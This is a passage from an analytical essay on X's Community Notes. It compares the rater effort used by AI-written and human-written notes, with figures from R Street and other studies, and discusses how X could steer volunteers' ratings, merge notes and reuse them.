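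The best reply to the principle is that a note nobody rates has not really received a human decision. If nine people from across the spectrum approve a note and no tenth person sees it before the deadline, leaving it unpublished does little to respect the community's judgement. This is a good reason to let AI bring the note to more people's attention, but not to let it cast the missing vote, since the tenth person might have noticed a mistake.

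### Helping people rate

AI could also make each volunteer's work easier. Checking the flood note properly means opening the 2019 article, finding the photograph and comparing it with the post. Li and colleagues propose that two AI systems debate the note instead. One looks for faults and might object that the article shows a different street. The other defends the note and might point to a shop sign that appears in both pictures. The rater reads the exchange and decides which side is right.

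The main purpose of assisting raters is to stop them from approving a note just because it sounds convincing, but it might also save time. R Street assumes a rating takes a minute and a half. If assistance cut that to one minute, the same volunteer hours would produce 50% more ratings. But a member who currently votes after a ten-second glance at a note would take longer to read a debate, so X might get fewer ratings of higher quality.

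Assistance could also make raters less independent. If everyone sees the same argument from the same model, a persuasive mistake could convince raters at both ends of the viewpoint line, and the bridging algorithm would count their agreement as strong evidence for the note. X could check for this by showing the debate to a random half of raters and comparing the two groups' answers on notes that experts have already examined.

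Evidence from note writing is encouraging. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a study of more than 800 people in which those who received counterarguments from a language model were more likely to write better notes. But raters only choose between three answers, so they may simply adopt the model's view.

X's Collaborative Notes pilot also uses AI in the rating stage, to revise notes based on volunteers' suggestions. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, the system checks whether the story has changed and whether earlier suggestions should be included. It drops revisions that make only minor changes. A rater who spots a missing detail can help fix the note, whereas a Not Helpful rating would only make it less likely to be published. Writing a suggestion takes more effort than choosing a rating, though, and the pilot's automated checks accept only notes in English.

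## Whether machine-written notes use fewer ratings per published note

If raters' time is scarce, AI-written notes should need no more of it per published note than human-written notes do. One measure is *ratings per published note*, which is all the ratings a group of notes received, including those on unpublished notes, divided by the number of notes X published. In the seven months that R Street studied, AI-written notes used 304 ratings per published note, compared with 908 for human-written notes.

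A writer's ratings per published note can be low because raters approve a larger share of its notes or because each note receives fewer ratings. Higher approval clearly makes better use of volunteers' time. Fewer ratings per note may do so too, or may only mean that few people saw the notes.

### Splitting the advantage in two

R Street took the notes in X's public data from September 2025 to 23 March 2026, separated the accounts enrolled as AI writers from the rest, and counted each group's ratings:

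| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Ratings | 1,724,015 | 31,895,441 |
| Published notes | 5,673 | 35,118 |
| Ratings per note | 54.8 | 81.3 |
| Publication rate | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Ratings per published note | 304 | 908 |

The last row is ratings per note divided by the publication rate, so the gap splits neatly:

$$\frac{908}{304} = \frac{18.0\%}{8.9\%} \times \frac{81.3}{54.8} \approx 2.0 \times 1.5$$

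X published AI-written notes twice as often as human-written ones, and the AI-written notes received about a third fewer ratings each. If they had received 81 ratings each and X had published the same number of them, they would have used about 451 ratings per published note, half the human figure.

R Street attributes part of the gap to ratings on rejected notes, which took raters an estimated 1,016 hours for AI writers and 27,496 for people. But people wrote far more notes. For each published note, rejected notes received about 7 ratings for AI writers and 31 for people. That difference explains only 24 of the 604 ratings in the gap.

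The comparison also includes human-written notes that defended a post as accurate, which could never have been published and which AI writers can't write. These made up about 17.6% of human-written notes. If they drew ratings at about the same relative rate as in 2025, leaving them out lowers the human figure to about 760 ratings per published note and narrows the gap from 3.0 times to 2.5 times. The 908 figure still measures the total demand that people's notes place on raters, but 760 is a fairer estimate of the ratings used for each correction they publish.

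Two other problems with the data matter less. About 1.9 million of the 35.5 million ratings belong to neither group in R Street's totals, but even if all of them were on AI-written notes, the AI figure would be 639. Many AI-written notes were only weeks old, and younger notes have fewer ratings, as *Fact-check?* points out about its own figures for 2026. But X had also had less time to publish them, so their age could have raised or lowered the figure of 304.

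AI writers produced only 7.4% of the notes in R Street's data. By early May 2026 eight of them were writing half of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, so it matters whether the advantage survived that growth. Miller and colleagues measured X's own Community Writer against all other writers, human and AI, from 2 to 29 June:

| | Community Writer | All other writers |
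|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 41% | 59% |
| Share of published notes | 52% | 48% |
| Share of ratings | 22% | 78% |

The same calculation gives:

$$\frac{78/48}{22/52} = \frac{52/41}{48/59} \times \frac{78/59}{22/41} \approx 1.56 \times 2.46 \approx 3.8$$

Other writers' notes used about 3.8 times as many ratings per published note as the Community Writer's. The Community Writer's higher publication rate accounts for a factor of about 1.6, and its lower number of ratings per note accounts for a factor of about 2.5. In R Street's data, the publication rate contributed more.

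Two other studies report enough to repeat the exercise, although neither set out to measure efficiency. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, which compares notes from February to early May 2026, X published 14.1% of AI-written notes and 9.0% of human-written ones. The field test in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* covers a single AI writer and the people who wrote notes on the same posts. In this table, a number above 1 favours the AI-written notes:

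| Source | Ratings per published note, AI and other | Total gap | From publication rate | From ratings per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Street | 304 and 908 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* | 235 and 840 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Miller and colleagues | not reported | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* | 455 and 610 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

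AI-written notes used fewer ratings per published note than human-written notes in all four comparisons. In the last comparison, though, X published a smaller share of the AI-written notes, and their advantage came entirely from receiving fewer ratings per note, published or not.

AI-drafted notes can still need many ratings per published note. X's Collaborative Notes pilot, in which a language model drafts a note and volunteers help revise it, had collected 211,850 ratings and suggestions by 5 May 2026, but only 1.8% of its notes were published. That is about 600 to 1,100 ratings and suggestions per published note, depending on whether the percentage refers to separate versions or to posts. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so a revised note needs new raters to replace the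 majority who don't return.

### When fewer ratings mean less work

Notes that nobody rates distort the split between the two factors. Suppose a writer's 100 notes receive 5,500 ratings and X publishes 18 of them, or about 306 ratings per published note. If the writer submits another 100 notes and nobody rates them, that figure stays the same, but the publication rate falls from 18% to 9% and ratings per note fall from 55 to 27.5. If the Community Writer has many unrated notes, its notes did better with the people who rated them than the factor of 1.6 implies.

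Miller and colleagues also report a measure that avoids this problem, the share of a writer's ratings that went to notes X published. It was 29% for the Community Writer and 17% for "top writers", the 3.5% of active human writers with the best records. The ratio of 1.7 is much smaller than 3.8, but the comparison is with stronger writers. If all of a writer's notes received half as many ratings and X still published the same ones, the writer's ratings per published note would halve but this share wouldn't change, so the share is a better guide to how well a writer chooses and words notes.

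The share has a different bias. It counts every rating on a published note as a success, including those that arrive after publication. Those late ratings also raise the number of ratings per published note, so a writer whose published notes become well known looks better on the share and worse on ratings per published note.

The Community Writer's published notes received 55% of all views of published notes, slightly more than their 52% share of the notes themselves, so the writer's low number of ratings per published note isn't the result of publishing notes on obscure posts. Dividing shares of views by shares of ratings gives it about 4.3 times as many views per rating as everyone else. This is good evidence of an advantage for readers, although many of its unpublished notes may have been on posts that few people saw.

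### Notes that arrive late

Timing also affects how many ratings a note gets. During the field test in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, from November 2025 to January 2026, AI writers could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it. On the 814 posts that had both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human-written notes came before the AI's note. An earlier note is visible for longer and X ranks it higher, so it has more chances to collect ratings. This helps explain why the AI-written notes had a median of 22 ratings and a mean of 59.5, against 51 and 109.9 for the human-written ones.

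The late arrival of its notes therefore made the AI writer look more efficient, but it probably also made those notes less likely to be published. A note with fewer ratings is less able to overcome the roughly nine phantom ratings in X's formula. X published 13.1% of the AI-written notes and 18.0% of the human-written ones, yet the AI writer still had fewer ratings per published note.

The difference nearly disappears among notes submitted at about the same time. The study matched 190 AI-written notes with 215 human-written notes submitted on the same posts within an hour. The AI-written notes received a median of 54 ratings and the human-written notes 57, and X published 21.6% of the AI-written notes and 22.8% of the human-written ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Only about 12% of the AI writer's notes had a match, so the result is imprecise, but it provides little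 evidence that this writer's notes needed fewer ratings.

To compare the notes themselves, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post, whether AI-written or human-written. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts. The study then reran X's scoring algorithm on those ratings alone.

The AI-written notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the human-written ones. After adjustment for differences between posts, the advantage was 0.019, which was statistically significant. More of the AI-written notes would have qualified for publication (2.40% against 1.89%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Both percentages are very low because the study kept only about eight ratings per note.

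People who rated every note on a post were similar to other raters in leniency and viewpoint, which eases the concern that they are unusual. A related comparison covered 21,978 cases in which one person rated both an AI-written and a human-written note on the same post. The person gave both notes the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI's note 15.8% of the time and the human's 13.2%.

So raters liked this AI writer's notes slightly better. Even a small advantage can save ratings when a note is close to passing. By X's formula, a note with average support of 0.50 needs 36 ratings to be published, while one with 0.52 needs 30. But that saving is far too small to explain a threefold gap.

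The result may not apply to the Community Writer, which screens its drafts much more heavily and proposes notes earlier. On posts where both it and another writer proposed a note in June, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it deleted, so lateness can't explain why its notes had so few ratings.

### What deletion adds

Early deletion is part of the explanation. It stops some of the Community Writer's weaker notes from collecting ratings, whereas failing notes written by people usually stay visible to raters.

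Suppose a writer submits 100 notes, of which X publishes nine with 60 ratings each and the other 91 fail after 40 ratings each. That comes to 464 ratings per published note. If the writer deletes 45 of the failing notes after five ratings each, the figure drops to 289, even though the notes are no better.

That saves raters work. But the figure would also improve if the deletions included a good note. If one of the 45 deleted notes would otherwise have been published, X would publish eight notes instead of nine, and the writer would use 323 ratings for each. That is still far fewer than 464, but readers would have lost a correction. Telling good deletions from bad ones requires counting the deleted notes that would have recovered, as well as the ratings per published note.

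The saving also depends little on who drafts the notes. X could offer human writers the same tool, or hide any note that its model predicts will almost certainly fail. Miller and colleagues simulated applying the deletion model to other writers' past notes when they compared note quality, but they don't report how many ratings this would have saved. That number would show how much of the factor of 2.5 comes from deletion.

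### The cost of one more published note

Much of the average of 304 ratings per published note comes from ratings on notes that had already passed or had little chance of passing, so another 304 ratings would not necessarily produce another published note.

Published notes keep collecting ratings after they qualify. By Laprevotte's figures, a typical note ends up with 57 ratings, although 18 can be enough to publish it. The extra ratings sometimes lead X to withdraw a note, so they aren't necessarily wasted, but they make the average higher than the number needed for publication.

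The next published note can need very few additional ratings. A note with 17 ratings and average support of 0.6 has a score of 0.39, and one more rating of the same kind would raise it to the 0.40 needed for publication. A note that one side likes and the other firmly rejects could receive hundreds of ratings without being published. The average number of ratings per published note includes the ratings spent on both kinds of note.

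Additional AI-written notes could also use more ratings per published note than the average suggests, because an operator that raises its output has to use drafts or posts it would previously have skipped. The Community Writer's second attempts and revisions in June give some idea of the effect. Only 5.5% of them were published, against 9.3% of its first attempts, so if each received as many ratings as a first attempt, they used about 1.7 times as many ratings per published note.

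None of these figures measures what raters would have done without the AI-written notes. If a member rates an AI-written note instead of a human-written one that needed one more favourable rating to be published, readers lose a correction, even if the AI-written note used few ratings.

### Are "not needed" ratings a waste?

Raters who mark a note Not Helpful can say why, and the most common reason they gave for AI-written notes was that the post didn't need a note. R Street counted 277,282 ratings that gave this reason, about 16% of all ratings on AI-written notes. The reason appeared in 50.6% of Not Helpful ratings on AI-written notes and 42.4% of those on human-written notes.

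At an assumed 1.5 minutes per rating, this took about 6,900 hours. R Street calls it "over-correction waste" and values it at roughly $103,500, using a wage of $15 an hour. In its examples, AI writers corrected posts that nobody was likely to take literally. One joke about a meme character received an accurate but unnecessary note explaining where the character came from.

The estimate of 6,900 hours is probably too high. It assumes 1.5 minutes per rating, which is enough time to read the post, check the note's claims and sources, and select reasons, but a rater who gets the joke can dismiss the note without opening a link. At ten seconds each, the same ratings would take about 770 hours.

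For notes that raters do check carefully, the assumption may be wrong in the other direction. AI-written notes had a median of 363 characters and an average of 2.2 links, compared with 245 characters and 1.4 links for human-written notes. If checking time rose in proportion to the number of links, R Street's threefold advantage in ratings would shrink to about 1.9-fold in hours.

R Street counts the "not needed" ratings as the only real cost of AI writing, because ratings on published notes helped to get them published. That leaves out ratings on notes that stalled for other reasons. R Street also values the AI writers' work at $577,000 to $3.4 million, which is what professionals would charge to produce all 31,464 notes at 20 minutes to two hours each. Counting only published notes lowers that to about $104,000 to $625,000. All the time raters spent on AI-written notes, priced the same way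 as the "not needed" ratings, comes to $646,500. The net benefit in dollars therefore depends almost entirely on whether unpublished notes have value and which ratings count as costs. It also reflects little of what a correction is worth to the people who read it.

One reply to R Street is that stopping unneeded notes is part of a rater's job. If raters couldn't object, X might attach pedantic corrections to harmless posts, and readers might start ignoring important notes. A "not needed" rating that prevents this is as useful as a Helpful rating that gets a good correction published.

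I find that persuasive about the rating but not about the submission.

The rater's work was useful, but a better filter could have removed the need for it. X also needs the first few ratings that call a note unnecessary, but it learns very little from the thirtieth.

The label is also an imperfect sign of over-correction. Someone who likes a false post may say it needs no note because they don't want it corrected. R Street's total covers all AI-written notes, including those X later published because enough other raters found them helpful.

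People also write unneeded notes. The AI-written notes drew about 49 "not needed" ratings per published note. R Street found that human-written notes had a slightly less favourable mix of ratings overall. If their share of Not Helpful ratings was at least as high as the AI writers', they drew at least 120 per published note. Some of those will have been on notes that defended a post, so the comparison is less direct.

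AI-written notes lose their advantage on the posts in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Among ratings of Not Helpful or Somewhat Helpful, raters chose "not needed" 42.5% of the time for AI-written notes and 26.0% for human-written ones. That is about 20 such ratings per published AI-written note and 18 per published human-written note. The AI writer's developers had already instructed it to skip satire and opinion and to write nothing when unsure, so a general instruction to be cautious isn't enough to prevent unneeded notes.

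## Which notes volunteers rate, and how their effort could be steered

Volunteers can skip any note, so the supply of ratings depends on which notes they choose to rate as well as on how many of them take part. X can influence those choices through what it shows them.

### Notes on harder claims

Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, tested whether raters avoid notes that take work to check. They collected 2,250 posts about vaccines, published between January 2024 and June 2025, each with at least one proposed note calling it misleading. They showed the posts, without the notes, to 382 survey participants in the United States. Two participants judged each post on five-point scales, including how believable the claim was and how difficult it would be to fact-check.

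X had published a note on 9.3% of the posts that participants judged easiest to check and on 5.0% of those they judged hardest. Each step up the difficulty scale lowered the odds of a published note by 19%, after adjustment for the post's likes and reposts and the author's followers. Claims that seemed both hard to check and believable are the falsehoods most likely to fool people, and X published a note on 4.6% of them, compared with 10.5% of the easy claims.

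People proposed just as many notes for hard claims as for easy ones, so a shortage of notes doesn't explain the gap. But the leading note on each post, which had 69 ratings on average, had about 6.5 fewer with each step in difficulty. Over the four steps from easiest to hardest, that adds up to about 26 ratings, or roughly a third. A second statistical model, designed for counts, gave a smaller fall of 7% per step, or about a quarter overall. The share of ratings marked Helpful also fell, by 0.8 percentage points per step, but that could be due to chance (p = 0.065).

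Harder claims therefore drew clearly fewer ratings and perhaps slightly worse ones. Wack and colleagues conclude that raters are unwilling to put in the effort. Differences in publication rate probably don't explain the whole decline. A note attracts more ratings once X publishes it, and Wack and colleagues appear to have counted final totals, but the publication rate fell by less than two percentage points per step. Publishing a note would have to bring it at least 350 extra ratings to explain the whole decline, far more than most published notes ever receive.

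It is less clear that the missing ratings caused most of the missing publications. The average number of ratings falls from about 79 for the easiest claims to 53 for the hardest. By X's formula, that raises the average support a note needs only from 0.45 to 0.47. The drop in the Helpful share, if it is real, would lower a note's support by about 0.03 on the assumptions used for the flood note. Slightly worse ratings would therefore reduce the chance of publication at least as much as fewer ratings would, for a note with an average number of them. Lost ratings matter more for a note that has few to begin with, since a fall from 20 to 15 raises the support it needs from 0.58 to 0.64.

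The notes on hard claims were also a little weaker. They cited fewer sources, and raters more often said the notes missed key points. An automated fact-check using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, found that the harder claims were no more likely to be true, so raters weren't just avoiding notes on accurate posts. But people who skip claims they feel unable to judge may be careful rather than lazy. The study had no data on why people skipped notes or how long they spent on the ones they rated.

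X's scoring system gives raters another reason to avoid hard claims. A member's rating score rises only when a note reaches a verdict that matches their rating, so a rater who spends half an hour checking a note about a vaccine study gains nothing if the note still has no verdict two weeks later. Someone who wants to earn the right to write notes will do better by rating notes on obvious fakes.

The two participants who judged each post often disagreed about its difficulty. Such disagreement usually makes a real relationship look weaker than it is, so the true effect on vaccine posts may be larger than the measured one. The effect has not been tested on posts about other subjects.

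### The influence of the most active raters

About 20% of raters give 80% of the ratings, and Nudo and colleagues found that this concentration has hardly changed since 2022. They also found that the most active tenth of raters were more politically one-sided than the rest and leaned Republican. This finding is based on 18.2 million ratings of notes on posts by authors whose party leaning other researchers had inferred.

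Raters also keep returning to notes on the same authors' posts. Nudo and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that someone who gives 500 ratings covers posts by about 234 authors, compared with 359 if they had rated notes at random. Some of this must reflect what X shows people, since a rater who follows a politician will keep seeing notes on that politician's posts.

To measure how much the busiest raters matter, the study removed all their ratings and ran X's published code again:

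| Most active raters removed | Share of all raters | Published notes | Rejected notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 152,565 | 111,429 |
| 10 | 0.0008% | 147,978 | 103,661 |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 144,503 | 97,881 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 137,535 | 86,362 |

The paper's percentages are a hundred times too small. For example, it gives 0.007% for the removal of 10,000 people, but 10,000 is about 0.8% of 1.3 million. The figure of ten raters is also uncertain, because the paper's text attributes the loss of 4,587 published notes to removing ten people, while its chart labels the same result as the removal of 100.

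The loss of 4,587 notes, or 3%, is a net figure. The published notes before and after the removal overlapped by 95.4%, which implies that about 5,800 notes lost their published status and about 1,250 others gained it.

Nudo and colleagues see this as evidence that a small, polarized group has a lot of power. But some of these people have rated tens of thousands of notes, so removing them takes ratings away from many notes at once. A note with an average support of 0.6 passes with 18 ratings and fails with 17, no matter who gave the 18th. The study didn't remove the same number of ratings from randomly chosen people, so it can't separate the effect of who these raters are from the effect of how much they rate.

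The test also let every note change status, while X locks notes after two weeks. Even with no one removed, the rerun published only 6% of notes, compared with about 10% on the real platform. The results are better evidence that many notes pass or fail by a narrow margin than that ten people control the system. With margins that narrow, a few extra ratings on a borderline note could change its outcome.

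### How X already directs raters

Most ratings come from people who see a post in their feed, so a post's audience largely determines how many ratings its notes get. In the vaccine data, doubling a post's likes and reposts was associated with about 16 more ratings on its leading note, a larger difference than the one associated with two steps of difficulty.

X also asks members to rate particular notes. Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking*, an undated page in X's guide, describes three kinds of prompt:

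- a tab that lists up to ten posts whose notes need more ratings
- previews of a proposed note, which some members see under the post
- alerts that X sends to a random selection of members

To choose notes for these prompts, X looks for recent posts that it expects to gain many likes and reposts. It favours notes that early raters liked, that may be close to the publication threshold and that don't yet have many ratings. It also considers the writer's record, including the share of their notes that raters found helpful.

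X considers a writer's record when it prompts volunteers to rate notes. The guide confirms that the record affects all three prompts, and Miller and colleagues report that "top writers" get priority in rating notifications. R Street states that the rating queue ignores writers' records and recommends changing that. It is wrong about the prompts, although it may be right about the larger number of ratings that come from ordinary browsing. Neither the guide nor Miller and colleagues give the weight X attaches to a writer's record or the share of ratings that come from the prompts.

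Top writers must have a lifetime hit rate of at least 4% and at least ten more published notes than rejected ones. X's own Community Writer would easily meet both conditions, but Miller and colleagues don't say whether AI accounts can be top writers. If they can, X would be giving its own accounts priority in its notifications, and it should disclose that.

Under one rule in the guide, notes that contain words such as "scam" or "dropship" are less likely to appear in the tab, because members complained that these notes were crowding out everything else. Notes about scams are among the most likely to win agreement, so X was willing to give up some easy publications to keep volunteers interested. It describes the rule as an experiment.

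Requests from ordinary users steer writers rather than raters, but they affect which notes compete for ratings. In the pilot version described by Community Notes, top writers saw requests on a post once it had at least five or one per 25,000 views, whichever was greater, so a post with a million views needed 40. *Request a Note*, a study of 98,685 posts on which users had asked for a note, found that only 12% received one that top contributors had written in response. Those notes got better and less divided ratings than others, but contributors tended to pass over the political posts that requesters cared about.

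Meta similarly prioritizes notes on recent, fast-spreading posts in its rating feed, and it may show notes more prominently when early raters agree that they are helpful.

### Sending raters to notes that are close to passing

X could get more from the same hours by directing raters to notes that need only a few more ratings. By its formula, a note with an average support of 0.8 needs 9 ratings, one with 0.6 needs 18 and one with 0.5 needs 36. Suppose many notes of each kind have 8 ratings so far, and X can persuade volunteers to give 100 more. If support stays the same, and no note passes with fewer than 10 ratings, this is what those 100 ratings could achieve:

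| Average support | Ratings still needed | Notes published with 100 more ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 3 |

The gain depends on how X measures a note's closeness to the threshold. The guide refers to a note's current helpfulness score, which the nine phantom ratings hold down when a note is new. A note with 5 ratings and a support of 0.8 scores 0.29, while a note with 30 ratings and a support of 0.45 scores 0.35 and so appears closer to the 0.40 threshold. But the second note needs 42 more ratings, and the first needs only 5. X's preference for notes without many ratings will correct some of this. Ranking notes by how many more ratings they need would correct it more directly.

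Good early ratings can also be misleading. Luck is a small problem, because a note that only 55% of people would approve has about a 1 in 400 chance of getting ten Helpful ratings out of ten. A bigger problem is that the first raters may all follow the same author and share the same views. Alerting randomly chosen members helps, since they are less likely to belong to the same group.

Instead of choosing raters at random, X could ask people whose side hasn't yet rated the note. If ten members from one end of the viewpoint line like the flood note, an eleventh rating from that end adds little information. The next few ratings from the other end will show whether the note has a chance. In an evenly split pool, half of all random alerts go to the side that has already answered, so choosing at random from only the other side would roughly halve the number of alerts needed. X could also identify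 one-sided notes sooner and stop asking people to rate them. But members on the smaller side would receive more requests than everyone else.

Ranking by closeness could also make the neglect of hard claims worse. Suppose an easy note and a hard one both have a support of 0.6, but the easy one has 12 ratings and the hard one has 9 because people have been skipping it. The easy note needs 6 more ratings and the hard one needs 9, so X would prompt people to rate the easy note first, and the hard one would fall further behind. Notes on divisive subjects face the same problem, because they tend to have lower support and need more ratings to pass.

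Wack and colleagues suggest giving members more credit for rating notes on difficult claims, alerting people with a good record in the subject, and passing neglected claims to professional fact-checkers. All three require X to recognize difficult claims, which is not easy. The 15 features the study measured in each post's text, including length, use of statistics and hedging words, together explained only 1.1% of the variation in perceived difficulty.

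The study also proposes a simpler signal, which is whether a note on a popular post still needs ratings after a set time. X wouldn't need to know why people had skipped the note. It could compare the note's number of ratings with the usual number for notes on similar posts, and send an alert if it fell well short.

Another protection is to reserve some ratings for notes picked at random instead of by the ranking. Members gave 5 to 6 million ratings a month in 2025, and one in twenty of a month's ratings would be enough to give about 27,500 notes ten ratings each. The real number would be smaller, because X can only steer the ratings it prompts. X already shows some members randomly picked notes and could expand that programme.

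X also loses some ratings by asking people whose ratings may not count yet. *Contributor helpfulness scores*, an older page of the Community Notes guide, sets a minimum of ten ratings before a new member's ratings may count. If that rule still applies, an alert about an urgent note is wasted on someone who has just joined. Many less active members give only about two ratings a month, so they would need about five months to reach ten. X could show newcomers older notes for practice and send urgent alerts to people whose ratings already count.

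### Favouring writers with good records

A writer's record is useful because X has it before anyone rates the note. The share of the ratings on a writer's past notes that went to notes X published would be a better guide to where the next rating would be useful than the verdict success rate, which R Street would use to rank writers. The success rate leaves out stalled notes, so a writer with 9 published notes, 1 rejected and 90 stalled would have a rate of 90%.

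Any ranking by past success can also reinforce itself. Suppose a top writer and a newcomer write notes that all have an average support of 0.6. X's alerts bring each of the top writer's notes 20 ratings, while each of the newcomer's gets 15. The top writer's notes score 0.41 and X publishes all of them, while the newcomer's score 0.38 and X publishes none. The next month's records will appear to show that X was right to favour the top writer.

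This complicates the finding in *Request a Note* that top contributors' notes receive better ratings. These contributors may well write better notes, since they had to earn their status. But priority in notifications could also bring their notes a wider range of raters.

X could give newcomers a fair trial with few ratings. Ten ratings on each of a new writer's first five notes would total 50, fewer than a typical published note receives. If X collected those ratings from randomly chosen members, it would also learn more about the writer than it does from whoever happens to see the posts.

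A writer's record on one subject may also be a poor guide to their notes on another. Someone who has exposed a hundred fake giveaways hasn't shown that they can explain a vaccine trial. Separate records for each subject would be fairer, but most people write too few notes for X to calculate them reliably. For those writers, early ratings on the note itself are more informative.

### Merging notes and revising them

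When several people propose notes on the same post, the notes split the available ratings. Three notes with 12 ratings each and an average support of 0.6 all score 0.34 and fail, whereas one note with the same average support and all 36 ratings would score 0.48.

*Supernotes* is designed for this situation. It combines existing notes on a post into a new one, which could use the clearest wording from one note and the best source from another. Miller and colleagues point out that its designers tested it offline with recruited participants, so it has not yet been shown to save ratings on the live platform.

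The saving may be smaller than the example suggests, because ratings on the old notes don't carry over to a merged one. If three notes already have 12 ratings each, any one of them needs only 6 more, while a merged note with the same support would need all 18. X would then do better to choose one of the three and send raters to it.

Merging makes more sense when the existing notes have weak support. A note with 12 ratings and support of 0.45 still needs 60 more ratings. If the merged version raised support to 0.6, it would need only 18, even though it would start with none. Merging before anyone has rated the separate notes also avoids losing ratings, but X then has little evidence about which parts people like.

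There may not be many notes to merge. Most posts in the vaccine study had only one proposed note, and the average was 1.15. On more than 92% of the posts that qualified for the ratings analysis, one note already had over 90% of the ratings. Famous posts can attract many more notes, but disagreement is often the obstacle for those posts. Combining the many notes on the Los Angeles election rumour would not have changed the minds of people who rejected the correction.

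In Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026, volunteers suggest changes to a single AI draft instead of writing rival notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* covers 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts up to 5 May. X published only 1.8% of these notes, far below the rate for other notes. The median note had only 5 raters, even counting everyone who rated any version.

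The suggestions do seem to improve some notes. The last version had a significantly higher helpfulness score than the first, and notes that went through more revisions gained more. Suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim were associated with an average gain of 0.085, which is large relative to the 0.40 threshold. However, some of the improvement is probably regression to the mean, because X is quicker to replace versions that rate badly, and a note with an unusually low first score tends to score higher next time even if the text is no better.

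Many suggestions also produce no change. About a fifth of them were arguments over whether the post needed a note, and another 5% were objections to the use of AI. The model adopted 38% of the suggestions about sources but only 1% of those that expressed a moral or personal judgement. A volunteer who writes such a comment would probably have helped more by rating another note.

Collecting ratings from scratch for each version of a note wastes the most rater effort. Most of the people who rated a first version did not return for the second, and only 21.7% rated the fifth. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* proposes carrying earlier ratings forward. The system would measure how opinions changed among people who rated both versions, and use that to estimate what the others would think of the new one.

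Suppose ten people rate the first version of the flood note and give it an average support of 0.3. Four of them return after a revision, and their support rises by 0.3. The new version needs 14 more ratings of the same quality if X counts only those four, but only 8 if X assumes that the other six would have changed their minds in the same way. But the four who returned may be the ones whose suggestions the model used, who are likely to be pleased with the result. Using the estimate for the other six to decide which notes to show raters would be safer than counting it towards publication.

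Collaborative Notes may still be useful despite these results, because nobody had proposed any other kind of note on 76.5% of the posts. However, the pilot adds to the work of volunteers who were already doing much of it, rather than drawing in the inactive majority. Participants had given an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes, and their views were more polarized.

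### Reusing one note on many posts

Volunteers can save the most effort when the same picture or video appears in many posts. X introduced notes on misleading images in May 2023 and on videos that September, although only top writers could write the video notes. Such a note is about the picture or video itself, so X can show it on other posts that contain the same one.

If the flood photograph appears in 20 posts, separate notes with an average support of 0.6 would need 18 ratings each, or 360 in total, while one note on the photograph itself would need only 18. After that, every new copy can carry the correction as soon as X recognizes the picture, without the usual wait of a day or so for people to write and rate a note.

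A shared note can also attract a more varied group of raters. People tend to rate notes on the same few authors, and a note on one politician's post may be seen mainly by that politician's followers and critics. If accounts from both ends of the viewpoint line post the flood photograph, members from both ends will see the same note and can provide the range of opinion the bridging algorithm needs.

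AI-written notes probably offer more scope for reuse than human-written ones. R Street found that AI writers labelled 39.4% of their notes as being about manipulated media, compared with 13.3% for people. Those figures don't show how many of the images appeared more than once, but fake and misdated images often spread through reposting.

However, a picture can mean different things in different posts. The note "This photograph was taken in 2019" corrects a post claiming the picture shows yesterday's flood, but it is pointless under a post about the town's past floods and may spoil an obvious joke. Raters who saw the note only under the false post would have had no reason to object. X could let members report that a note doesn't fit a particular post and remove it there, without lowering its score elsewhere.

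Reuse would also spread mistakes. The false note about the MSNBC clip of the Boston protest never won approval, but if it had, it would have appeared under every copy of the video. A note that will appear on hundreds of posts should need more evidence than one for a single post. Even if X required 100 ratings before reusing a note, that would be only 5 ratings for each of the 20 flood posts.

Reusing a note is harder when people repeat a claim in their own words. A computer can match two copies of a photograph fairly reliably, but it would have to interpret two differently worded posts to tell whether they make the same claim. One might state a rumour as fact while the other quotes it to deny it. When a claim has been reworded, an AI writer could adapt a note that raters had already approved. Volunteers would then only need to check whether the note fitted the new post, which would be much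 faster than checking the original evidence again.

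## Whether ratings have thinned and raters have tired

X needs such savings more if ratings have become scarcer since September 2025, when it admitted the first AI writer. AI writers could have made ratings scarcer by spreading the same number over more notes, or by tiring volunteers until they rate less.

### Ratings per note

*Fact-check?* reports how many notes contributors wrote each year and how many ratings those notes had by 1 October 2026. Its totals work out at these monthly averages:

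| Year | Notes a month | Ratings per note | Ratings a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30,400 | 63 | 1.9 million |
| 2024 | 87,200 | 75 | 6.5 million |
| 2025 | 67,500 | 83 | 5.6 million |
| 2026, to 1 October | 97,400 | 50 | 4.9 million |

Notes written in 2026 have about 40% fewer ratings each than notes written in 2025. The number of notes a month rose by 44% and ratings fell by 12%, so the extra notes explain most of the change. Compared with 2024, however, the main cause of the decline is that volunteers give fewer ratings. People wrote 87,000 notes a month that year without any official AI writers, and those notes still averaged 75 ratings.

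*Fact-check?* attributes the low figure for 2026 to age, since newer notes have had less time to collect ratings. Age probably explains only a small part of it, because most ratings arrive early. For 2026 to catch up with 2025, two fifths of its notes' eventual ratings would still have to arrive. In Laprevotte's sample of older waiting notes, more than two thirds received no ratings from established raters after the third day. Published notes collect ratings for longer, but even if every September note had received only half its eventual ratings, the 2026 average would rise only from 50 to 53.

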